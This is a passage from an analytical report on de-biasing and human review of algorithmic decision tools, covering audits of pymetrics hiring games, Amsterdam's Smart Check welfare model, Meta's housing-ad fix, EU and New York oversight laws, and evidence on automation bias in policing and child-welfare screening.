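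The best-supported explanation is that people improve on an algorithm when they have information it lacks. In Colorado, the improvement came from choices that the score could not have determined, and the better bail judges used facts that the algorithm didn't have. Grimon and Mills suggest that keeping the new allegation out of the algorithm also helped, by reminding workers that their own expertise mattered. The trial could not test this conjecture, because every team used the same algorithm.

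The evidence on how time affects decisions is weaker. Jobindex tells recruiters to spend less time on each job in busy periods. Kaya and Bogers think this may explain why the balance between men and women varies from month to month, but they didn't test it. In Colorado, the score helped most in cases with long discussions, but those were also the harder cases, so the result doesn't show that giving a team more time would improve its decisions.

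Freedom to disagree with the algorithm is not enough by itself. Kentucky's judges had it, along with information that the risk score lacked, and they used that freedom to treat Black defendants more harshly. The Colorado workers decided as a group, had to reach agreement, and used a score that came with no recommended decision. Any of these differences might explain the better result, and so might the difference between a courtroom and a social-work office.

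## Audits of de-biased systems in use

The field trials measured how using a tool changes people's decisions. There is much less evidence on the effect of de-biasing a tool once an organisation relies on it. Most of that evidence comes from audits, which usually don't compare the de-biased tool with the same tool before de-biasing.

### De-biasing before release at pymetrics

The US company pymetrics screened job applicants with short online games it designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes how pymetrics built a separate model for each job. Usually, 50 to 100 of the employer's successful staff played the games. pymetrics then trained the model to distinguish their results from those of a sample of other players, without giving it anyone's race or sex.

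pymetrics de-biased its system by choosing between candidate models. It ran each one on a separate test set, typically of more than 10,000 past players who had stated their race and sex, with equal numbers from each demographic group. It looked for a model that predicted well with small gaps between groups, and released it to the employer only if the impact ratio was at least 0.8 for every group at two different cut-offs.

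In the summer of 2020, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues checked whether pymetrics screened its models for bias as it claimed. They examined the code for seven completed models and the full data for one of them, and found that the code calculated the four-fifths test correctly. They also tried to get a biased model past the test by supplying manipulated staff results, but the software either flagged the model or removed the bias. An employee could still have uploaded a model without running the test. To prevent this, pymetrics required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist.

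pymetrics paid for the audit, and four of the paper's eight authors worked there. The auditors took the money as a university grant before they delivered their findings, and they published the contract. Their narrow scope is a bigger limitation than the payment. They didn't check the yearly retests that pymetrics said it ran on real applicants, and they couldn't establish whether the test group resembled the people who would apply for a particular job. A pass therefore meant an expected impact ratio of at least 0.8 among past players. The ratio among actual applicants could be different.

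In 2022, researchers at pymetrics published results for about 400,000 actual applicants whom 60 models had screened for 26 employers. The average impact ratio was 0.93 for Black applicants and 0.97 for Hispanic applicants, both compared with White applicants, and 0.98 for women compared with men. The researchers calculated that a conventional cognitive ability test that passed half of White applicants would pass only 16% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.32. The games would be a large improvement on that ratio, but the 0.32 comes from typical score gaps in older research, not from giving the same applicants both tests.

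Individual jobs can have ratios well below the average of 0.93. Across the 52 jobs with enough Black applicants, the ratios had a standard deviation of 0.10. If they followed a bell curve around 0.93, about one job in ten would fall below 0.8.

### How pooling hides a gap

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) examined each position separately. pymetrics gave them data on 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022, and could not veto their findings. They counted a position as having adverse impact on a group if its impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

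| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Positions tested | Adverse impact | Adverse impact after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

With all positions pooled, the ratio of the Black rate to the White rate is 0.90 (52.5/58.3), which passes the four-fifths rule. But 82 individual positions failed it for Black applicants. Some gaps among hundreds of positions will look significant by chance, so the last column corrects for the number of tests. The correction limits the expected share of false alarms to 5% of the positions it flags, or about 4 of the 82.

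A small example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a vendor screens applicants for a warehouse job and a finance job.

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Black rate ÷ White rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 70 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.17 |
| Finance | 35 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.70 |
| Both together | 105 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 0.95 |

The finance model has adverse impact on Black applicants. The warehouse model favors Black applicants, which nearly cancels out that impact in the combined results, but Black applicants for finance jobs are still disadvantaged.

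Pooling can hide a gap even if no job favours Black applicants. Suppose the warehouse recommends 80% of both groups, and 160 of the 200 Black applicants apply there but only 40 of the 200 White applicants do. Finance still recommends 35% of Black applicants and 50% of White ones. The pooled rates are then 71% for Black applicants and 56% for White ones, because most Black applicants applied to the warehouse, which recommends a larger share of applicants than finance does.

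The US guidelines assess adverse impact job by job, so the position-level results are the relevant ones for an employer. Bommasani and colleagues point out that New York City's guidance on auditing hiring tools seems to allow vendors to merge data from many employers. If so, a vendor could pass an audit with models like those in the example.

The gaps in the affected positions were also large, averaging about 29 percentage points for Black applicants. Black applicants sent 39,986 applications to these positions, and the researchers calculate that 11,513 more of them would have been recommended at the rate of the most favoured group. Such gaps are far too wide to result from models that only just missed the threshold.

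In the study, Black applicants sent 25.87% of their applications to positions with adverse impact on them, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' summary for a general audience, mistakenly gives the first figure as a share of applicants. The 10.6% is a share of the 772 positions with enough data, not of all 1,746.

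The results for sex were much better. Only 17 positions (1.75%) had adverse impact on women and one had adverse impact on men, so nearly all the models met pymetrics' target for sex.

### Limits of the pymetrics evidence

About 60% of applicants have no race on record, partly because employers could decide whether pymetrics collected it. This left some positions with too little data to test, so Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercount the affected positions and applicants. The number of positions is probably an undercount, but the percentage could be too high or too low because the untested positions may differ from the tested ones. The racial categories are also American, although many of the applicants lived in India, the UK or elsewhere.

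Nobody has published results on these data for the same models before de-biasing, so the study can't show whether de-biasing helped. Without it, the share of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants might have been 30%, for example, or 12%. Stanford HAI overstates the evidence when it says the tools increase racial bias, because showing that would also require knowing how the employers would have chosen without them.

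The cause of the failures is uncertain too. The most plausible explanation is that a job's real applicants differed from the past players in the test group. The auditors worried about this in 2020, but neither study tested it. Another possible cause is that employers could ask for changes to the standard process. Pymetrics said it replaced models that failed on real applicants, so it may have later withdrawn some of the 82. The data end in 2022, the year another company bought pymetrics, so they may not describe the current product.

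The study includes no hiring decisions, but the number of applications suggests how much recruiters could have corrected. The average position attracted about 2,400, so recruiters probably never read most of those the model did not recommend. That left them little chance to select someone the model had passed over, though they could easily reject someone it had recommended. Recruiters may correct more when there are fewer applications. Bommasani and colleagues cite research in which people in the bottom half of a ranking made the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time.

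The study also describes a harm that an audit by group would miss. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. If each position had independently rejected 42% of its applicants, the dataset's average, the figure would have been about 3%. pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so someone who scored badly with one model often scored badly with the next.

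The repeatedly rejected applicants were suitable for some jobs. When the researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models, each person got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. Some may still have been a poor fit for the jobs they wanted, and the study did not measure how well anyone would have done the work. Choosing a model for equal group rates does nothing to prevent this kind of repeated rejection. However, the rejections did not cluster this way in a separate study that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US employers, which used a mix of screening methods.

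### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had a better chance to learn whether de-biasing works, because it tested its model before and after de-biasing, and then on live applications. When someone applies for welfare in the city, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit the applicant's home. The city built a model called Smart Check to take over this first screening.

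Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports a forecast that the city's welfare model, Smart Check, would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. Amsterdam stated in *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, that the model chose applications better than an employee could and treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics.

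The plan also included human review. One employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second would investigate it and a third would decide on the benefit. The city trained staff to use the model's output and wrote instructions to guard against automation bias. A wrongly flagged applicant therefore didn't automatically lose their benefit, but could still face an intrusive investigation.

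Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model's code and documents. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and sent them the totals. The city could not reproduce all of its earlier figures exactly, but the overall results were the same.

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out sex, nationality and age. Staff had labelled more than half of the training cases as worth investigating, but in ordinary work they flagged only about 7% of people. The city also admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation.

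In the first test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Unusually, the city also measured its caseworkers' errors. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

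### Four measures of the same model

Lighthouse Reports published four fairness measures for the original model. Applied to 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, the published percentages give these rounded counts:

| Per 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Did not need investigating | 530 | 403 |

Each measure divides two of these numbers.

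| Measure | Formula | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | flagged ÷ all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | wrongly flagged ÷ flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | wrongly flagged ÷ people who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by three of the measures but Dutch applicants worse by the false discovery rate, meaning that a larger share of its flags on Dutch applicants were wrong. The results differ partly because the groups have different base rates. The counts imply that 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applicants in these data needed investigating, according to the staff who labelled them. Both figures are far above the 7% that caseworkers normally flagged, so the data probably contain a much higher proportion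 of suspicious cases than ordinary applications do.

The city chose to equalise the false positive share so that each group would bear an equal burden of wrongful investigations. This is defensible, but it still leaves innocent people in one group more likely to be flagged than those in the other. If the model wrongly flagged 137 people per 1,000 in both groups, it would flag 26% of the Dutch applicants who did not need investigating (137/530) and 34% of the non-Dutch ones (137/403).

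To narrow the gap, engineers reweighted the training data by nationality and label. The city had chosen to measure bias by false positive share, and on the 2021–22 applications the new model's share was almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants, and for Dutch and non-Dutch ones. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

The de-biasing worked less well by other measures. The gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that gap grew too. The city had not checked for bias against parents, so it would not have noticed this second increase without the journalists' analysis.

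### Gaps that can shrink together

The impossibility results discussed earlier rule out perfect equality but still allow smaller gaps on several measures at once. Lighthouse Reports is therefore wrong to describe it as a mathematical certainty that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another.

Smart Check's figures provide a counterexample. Suppose the city randomly removed 100 of the 530 flags on non-Dutch applicants. About a third of the flags were wrong, so about 144 of the remaining 430 would be wrong.

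| Gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants | Original model | After removing 100 flags at random |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 18 points | 8 points |
| False discovery rate | 6 points | 6 points |
| False positive share | 4 points | 1 point |
| False positive rate | 18 points | 10 points |

Three gaps shrink and the fourth stays the same. Suppose better data also let the model avoid 30 of the 137 wrong flags on Dutch applicants. The false discovery rates would then be about 34% for Dutch and 33% for non-Dutch applicants, and all four gaps would be smaller than in the original model.

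Removing flags at random would be a poor policy, because the city would miss about 67 more applications that needed investigating and would treat people differently by nationality. But the example shows that "always" is wrong. The larger gap in false discovery rates resulted from how this particular model changed, and the city could have looked for a version that avoided it.

### The 2023 pilot

The city then used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, and from April to July according to the Algorithm Register.

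| | Expected from earlier tests | Measured in the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Number of investigations | Fewer than under caseworkers | More |
| Share of flags that were justified | Higher than under caseworkers | About the same |
| Wrong flags by nationality | Dutch and non-Dutch about equal | More for Dutch applicants |
| Wrong flags by sex | More for men | 22% more likely for women |

The comparison with caseworkers is less certain than the comparison between groups. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city had to compare the model with caseworkers' results from an earlier period, when the applications may have been different.

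Investigations probably increased because the model was trained on data in which more than half of the cases were worth investigating, which led it to overestimate how many ordinary applicants should be investigated. Lighthouse Reports also found far more false positives relative to false negatives in the pilot, which suggests that the model's cut-off score of 0.56 was too low. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of flags but might not have corrected the bias.

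It is harder to explain why the bias reversed and the model began to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals more often. The city reweighted only by nationality and made no correction for sex, and the pilot's applicants were not the ones in the earlier test, but these facts do not prove the cause. The reweighting may have overcorrected for the new applicants, even though it looked about right on the old ones. The applicants may have changed in ways that affected the two groups differently.

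Biased labels are another possibility. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs a civic AI laboratory at the University of Amsterdam, warned that a model trained on past investigations could copy the investigators' mistakes. Staff also judged which of the pilot's flags were wrong. If they agreed too readily with flags on non-Dutch applicants, they would have recorded too few false positives in that group, and the model would have looked more biased against Dutch applicants than it was.

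Chance may also have played a part, and the 22% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many people the model wrongly flagged. Suppose the pilot had 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, about 22% more. A gap that wide would arise by chance about 15% of the time. If the model had instead wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women, also about 22% more, the gap would arise by chance only about 4% of the time.

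In November 2023 the Amsterdam official responsible for social affairs ended the pilot, although the project manager had wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Ending the pilot protected applicants from a model that had not delivered its expected benefits, but it returned them to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, were also biased against women and Dutch nationals.

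### Meta's change to housing ads

Meta's fix has lasted longer than Amsterdam's and has had regular outside checks. A landlord who advertises on Facebook chooses an eligible audience, such as adults in one city, and Meta's algorithms then decide which of those people see the ad. In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, alleging that these algorithms discriminated between users by relying partly on legally protected characteristics, according to the US Department of Justice's summary of *United States v. Meta Platforms*. Meta settled, paid the maximum penalty of $115,054 and agreed to build the fix, which it calls the Variance Reduction System.

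The system is meant to make the people who see a housing ad resemble the eligible audience in sex and estimated race. Under the settlement, "variance" measures the remaining difference. It is roughly the share of ad views that would have to move to another group for the viewers to match the eligible audience. For example, if half of the eligible audience are women but women receive 380 of an ad's 1,000 views, 120 views would have to move from men to women, so the variance is 12%.

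In January 2023 Meta and the Justice Department agreed on targets for the share of housing ads that must stay within 10% and 5% variance. The consulting firm Guidehouse, which Meta proposed and the department accepted, checks the results. In Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), the company announced that it had passed the first check. It passed the next four as well. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) reports these results for May to August 2024, for ads with at least 300 views:

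| Ads within the limit | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% variance | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, 5% variance | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race, 10% variance | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race, 5% variance | 56.8% | 64.0% |

The results for race had improved since the last four months of 2023, when Guidehouse found that 81.3% of ads were within 10% variance and 58.8% were within 5%. Meta therefore did more than the settlement required, and its results were still improving in the system's second year. But about one ad in six still had a racial variance above 10%.

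The targets are useful for holding Meta to its agreement, but meeting them doesn't show how much the system achieved without a starting point for comparison. If 75% of ads had already been within 10% racial variance before the change, the system would have added about 9 percentage points by mid-2024, compared with 34 if only 50% had been.

The race figures are also less precise than they look, because Meta doesn't record users' race. It estimates race from surnames and places of residence, then adds random noise to protect privacy. In tests on artificial data, Guidehouse found that the results depended on the level of confidence required to assign someone to a group, but it judged Meta's 50% threshold reasonable. It also found that some views were missing from the calculations, but too few to change whether Meta met its targets.

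A more basic problem is that the settlement counts views instead of people. Suppose an ad's eligible audience is half women. If 500 men see the ad once and 100 women see it five times each, men and women each account for 500 views. The variance is zero, even though the ad reached five times as many men as women. The targets also count every ad equally, so Meta could in principle meet them while a few very large campaigns remained unbalanced.

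*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, which the mathematics section cited on levelling down, tested the system from an advertiser's position by running real ads with and without it. It found that the system reduced variance, so the improvement was not just a product of Meta's own reporting. This is stronger evidence of an effect than the compliance reports because it includes a comparison without the fix.

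The researchers also found that advertisers paid more for each person they reached when the system was on, so the same budget reached fewer people. For example, if the cost per person rose from 2 cents to 2.5 cents, a landlord's $100 would reach 4,000 people instead of 5,000. The audience would be better balanced, but 1,000 people would miss an ad for a home they might have wanted, possibly including members of the group the settlement was meant to help.

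This cost may be avoidable. In the researchers' tests, a simpler method of their own showed ads to more people in every group than Meta's system did, and it cost advertisers less. They used the tools available to ordinary advertisers, so Meta would still have to test whether the method works across its whole platform.

The settlement's targets don't cover the total number of ads shown, so the system could pass every compliance check despite this drawback. Meta has since extended the system to job and credit ads, where the same trade-off could affect who hears about a vacancy or a loan. Next TV's *Meta's Targeted Ad System Now Under Court Oversight* reported that court supervision of the housing settlement would run until June 2026.

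## Legal duties and records of human review

A court settlement requires outside reviewers to check Meta's ad system. Other organisations have to follow general law. The most relevant rules are Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which both concern human review, and New York City's Local Law 144, which concerns audits for bias.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

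Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The rule has exceptions, but people can often still ask for a human to intervene when one applies.

The word "solely" greatly narrows the rule. It covers a bank that lets a model refuse loans on its own, but if an employee clicks "confirm" on each refusal, the bank could argue that the rule doesn't apply. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, points out that this gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer who does nothing useful.

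Joint guidance from EU data protection authorities requires human involvement to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". Under the UK regulator's guidance, rubber-stamping a decision does not take it outside Article 22. Neither gives a test for distinguishing meaningful review from token review, such as a minimum time per case or a share of errors that reviewers should catch. The EDPS suggests that organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations should treat the system as if it decided alone, but as practical advice, not as an interpretation of the law.

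The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 as part of a wider revision of EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the change would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi also reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that an early draft by the member states had dropped the proposal. According to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), the member states agreed their position on the whole package on 21 October 2026. They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the existing Article 22 remained in force.

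### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* lists what overseers must be able to do, including understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act names explicitly.

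In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They identify several weaknesses in how it does so.

The first is that the Act calls for awareness, which may not reduce errors. A developer might try to comply by putting a warning in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this shouldn't be enough, because Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, and that requirement means little unless someone checks whether the warning works. Their reading is plausible, but the Act doesn't specify what a developer would have to measure.

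A second weakness is that the duty falls on the developer, while the organisation using the system controls many causes of automation bias. For example, the insurer, not the developer, decides how many claims a reviewer handles each day. Article 26 requires the user organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could read the two articles together, so that each party has to deal with the causes it controls.

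Breaches would also be hard to prove. If a recruiter accepts a model's mistaken rejection of a good candidate, the recruiter may have trusted the model too much, or may have read the CV carefully and made the same mistake. A single decision isn't enough to tell which happened, and re-running the process as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine reviewers' instructions or check time stamps for suspiciously fast decisions.

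They also warn that a developer worried about automation bias might encourage people to override outputs too often. Overriding too many correct outputs can make the final decisions worse, as explained in the section on mathematics.

None of this has been tested in practice, because Article 14 does not apply yet. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It moved the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. Hiring, credit and police systems are in the stand-alone group.

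The same amendments make de-biasing somewhat easier. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. An organisation that doesn't know its applicants' ethnicity can't compare selection rates between ethnic groups, a problem that has badly affected audits in New York.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced it since July 2023. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex and race every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1,500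 per violation per day.

The law doesn't set a minimum impact ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might face a claim under ordinary discrimination law. The audit covers only the tool's output, not the recruiters' final choices.

Human review can exempt a tool from the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it exclusively, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. A firm whose recruiters give the score and the interview equal weight could decide that it needs no audit. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues found only 13 audit reports. They could not tell how many employers without a report were breaking the law, because employers have so much discretion over whether it applies to them.

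Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone.

Even the ratios above 0.8 are often unreliable, because 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.90. Another 40 applicants haven't stated their sex. If all 40 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 45/140, or 32%, and the ratio would be 0.64. If the tool selected them all, the women's rate would be 85/140, or 61%, which is higher than the men's.

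Gerchick and colleagues calculated this kind of range for the published audits that reported how many people had missing data. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. That case is unlikely, since it assumes that everyone with missing data belongs to the same group. If these people instead had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure would be 28%.

Some audits also gave little information about the employer's own hiring. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, which can hide gaps in individual jobs, as the pymetrics data showed. Auditors can also use test data if there isn't enough real data, and 16% of the reports included it. At least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so that audit would tend to find equal treatment however the tool scored real applicants.

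The city has done little to catch these problems. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement of the law "ineffective". City officials had reviewed 32 published audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's helpline, which misdirected 75% of them. The city may have received few complaints partly because it was hard to make one. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

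### Green's case against relying on human review

None of the three rules expressly requires an organisation to show that its reviewers catch errors. Green, who co-wrote papers on some of the early experiments with risk scores, found that this gap was widespread when he surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. He sorted them into three approaches.

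| Approach | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20 | A nominal reviewer is enough to avoid the rule |
| Stress the reviewer's freedom to disagree | 14 | People often override the wrong outputs |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | No document defines what counts as meaningful |

Green argues that these policies are flawed because most research finds people unable to do what the policies expect of them, and because a promise of human review makes it easier for agencies to adopt poor algorithms. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin, for example, accepted the use of risk scores in sentencing partly because judges remained free to disagree with them. If a score then leads to an unjust sentence, the developer and the court system can blame the judge for not overriding it.

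He proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that the planned human review works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. Without that evidence, the agency should not use the algorithm. The agency would have to open the justification to public review and get approval before going ahead. He does not conclude that agencies should let algorithms decide alone.

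The first flaw looks less general now than it did in 2021, when much of the evidence came from laboratory experiments, often with members of the public. Field trials in Colorado and Dane County have since produced results more favourable to reviewers, but the Kentucky study of judges' overrides did not. Review seems to work better in some settings than in others, which is a good reason to ask each agency for evidence, as Green suggests.

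The second flaw, a false sense of security, can arise wherever an organisation counts human review as a safeguard without checking what it achieves, even if people are sometimes good reviewers.

Other researchers would keep the duty of human review but strengthen it. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the AI Act to refer to the latest research on automation bias. This would be easier to introduce than Green's system of public approval, but general research can't establish whether the reviewers in a particular benefits office catch errors. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, written before the Act became law, went further and called for two requirements that Article 14 does not include. Checks on high-risk systems would include randomised trials of human oversight, and organisations would not be allowed to use a system in its current form if it had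 biases that oversight could not prevent.

Another defence of human review is that people should make important decisions about other people, even if they sometimes make more mistakes than an AI would. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act may reflect this view, since it covers the risk of trusting AI too much but not the risk of trusting it too little. Green also accepts that some decisions need individual judgment. But an agency that keeps a reviewer for this reason can't assume that the reviewer also protects people from wrong outputs.

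### Face recognition and other failures of review

Police face-recognition systems compare a photo or video image with stored pictures and suggest possible matches. An officer is supposed to check the match before acting on it. Washington State, for example, requires "meaningful human review" of important government decisions that use face recognition.

According to Green's summary of a study of live face recognition in London, officers judged matches to be correct at three times the true rate. At least two-thirds of the matches they accepted were therefore wrong. For example, if 20 of 100 matches were right and officers accepted 60, at least 40 of the accepted matches would be wrong.

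The officers in this example would have rejected 40 of the 80 wrong matches, halving the number of innocent people at risk of being stopped. But most of the people they did stop would still have been wrongly matched.

Detroit police arrested a man because of a face-recognition match that Green describes as clearly incorrect, the first known arrest of this kind in the United States. The case is strong evidence that a person can fail to stop even an obvious error, but we can't tell how often this happens without knowing how many matches officers checked and how many wrong ones they rejected.

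The AI Act will require a stronger check for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each accepted half of all wrong matches and their mistakes were independent, a quarter would get past both. The real figure would probably be higher, because two faces that look alike to one officer will often look alike to another. EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities from the second check as disproportionate, so the rule may not apply to some of the uses in which a wrong match does the most harm.

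Evidence from another English police force is harder to interpret. In 2017 Durham Constabulary introduced a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending, to help officers decide whether to charge them or offer them a rehabilitation programme. The EDPS presents it as a classic case of automation bias because officers often followed the tool's recommendation. But officers would also often agree with the tool if it was usually right. To show automation bias, a researcher would need cases where the tool was wrong and officers had information that should have made them doubt it.

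Review can also fail because the reviewers have no power. In 2020 the exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to adjust school-leavers' grades in England, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Teachers may have been too generous, so the 40% figure is not an error rate. The EDPS notes that Ofqual had an external advisory group, but that the group could not change the algorithm.

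### The Allegheny score error

The best-documented success comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20. The tool labelled the riskiest reports "mandatory", and screeners could decline to investigate these only with a supervisor's approval.

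The county later discovered that a technical fault had made some scores wrong. The software sometimes read parts of a family's history as zero when they were not. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones screeners saw. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding those where screeners had no choice.

| Reports after the tool's introduction | Share that screeners sent for investigation |
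|---|---|
| Labelled mandatory, all reports | 66% |
| Labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, other reports | about 30% |

Screeners were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among reports that should have been labelled mandatory, they investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. But they followed most of the mistaken mandatory labels, overriding 43% of them, compared with 34% of all mandatory labels.

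The screeners did take the tool into account. They investigated 71% of the reports that qualified for the mandatory label after its introduction, up from 58% of those that would have qualified before. The investigations suggest that many of their corrections were justified. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

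De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to the original records was an important reason for the success. Screeners heard the allegation and could look up the family's history in the county's database, which was still correct when the tool's version was not. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. New staff who had always worked with a score might not do as well.

The researchers also considered whether showing screeners the data behind each score would have helped. Screeners might have noticed the false zeros, or they might have trusted the display and stopped looking at the original records. Screeners did correct many individual cases, but the fault continued.

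In this study, a "wrong" score is one that differs from what the model should have displayed, so the results don't measure how well screeners caught the model's ordinary mistakes. Some differences arose because a family's records changed after the call, so screeners could not always have had the recalculated score when they decided. The errors also weren't randomly assigned, so reports with wrong scores may have differed from the others in ways that made them easier to judge.

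### Reading override, time and appeal records

Comparing the number of known failures, such as the Detroit arrest, with the number of known successes, such as Allegheny, would be misleading because successes are less likely to become public. The victim of a wrongful arrest can complain, sue and talk to journalists, but when an officer rejects a wrong match, the person in the photo never hears about it. The Allegheny corrections became known only because the county was open about its fault and shared its data. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that such faults are fairly common but that this openness is not.

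Override rates avoid this problem because they include every case, but they don't measure how many errors remain. For example, reviewers at two benefits offices could each check 1,000 decisions and override ten, yet leave different numbers of errors uncorrected.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs before review | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 8 | 8 |
| Right outputs overridden | 2 | 2 |
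| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 4 | 94 |

Suppose Office A has a good model and careful reviewers, while Office B has a poor model and reviewers who miss 92% of its errors. Someone would have to examine a random sample of the outputs that reviewers accepted to tell the two offices apart. An accurate check of 200 such outputs from each office would probably find at most one error at Office A and about 19 at Office B.

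Records of time per case are better evidence of bad review than of good review. If an insurer gives a reviewer 400 claims in an eight-hour day, the reviewer has an average of 72 seconds for each. If reading a typical file takes ten minutes, the reviewer can't have read most of the files. But a reviewer who spends ten minutes on every file may still accept whatever the model recommends.

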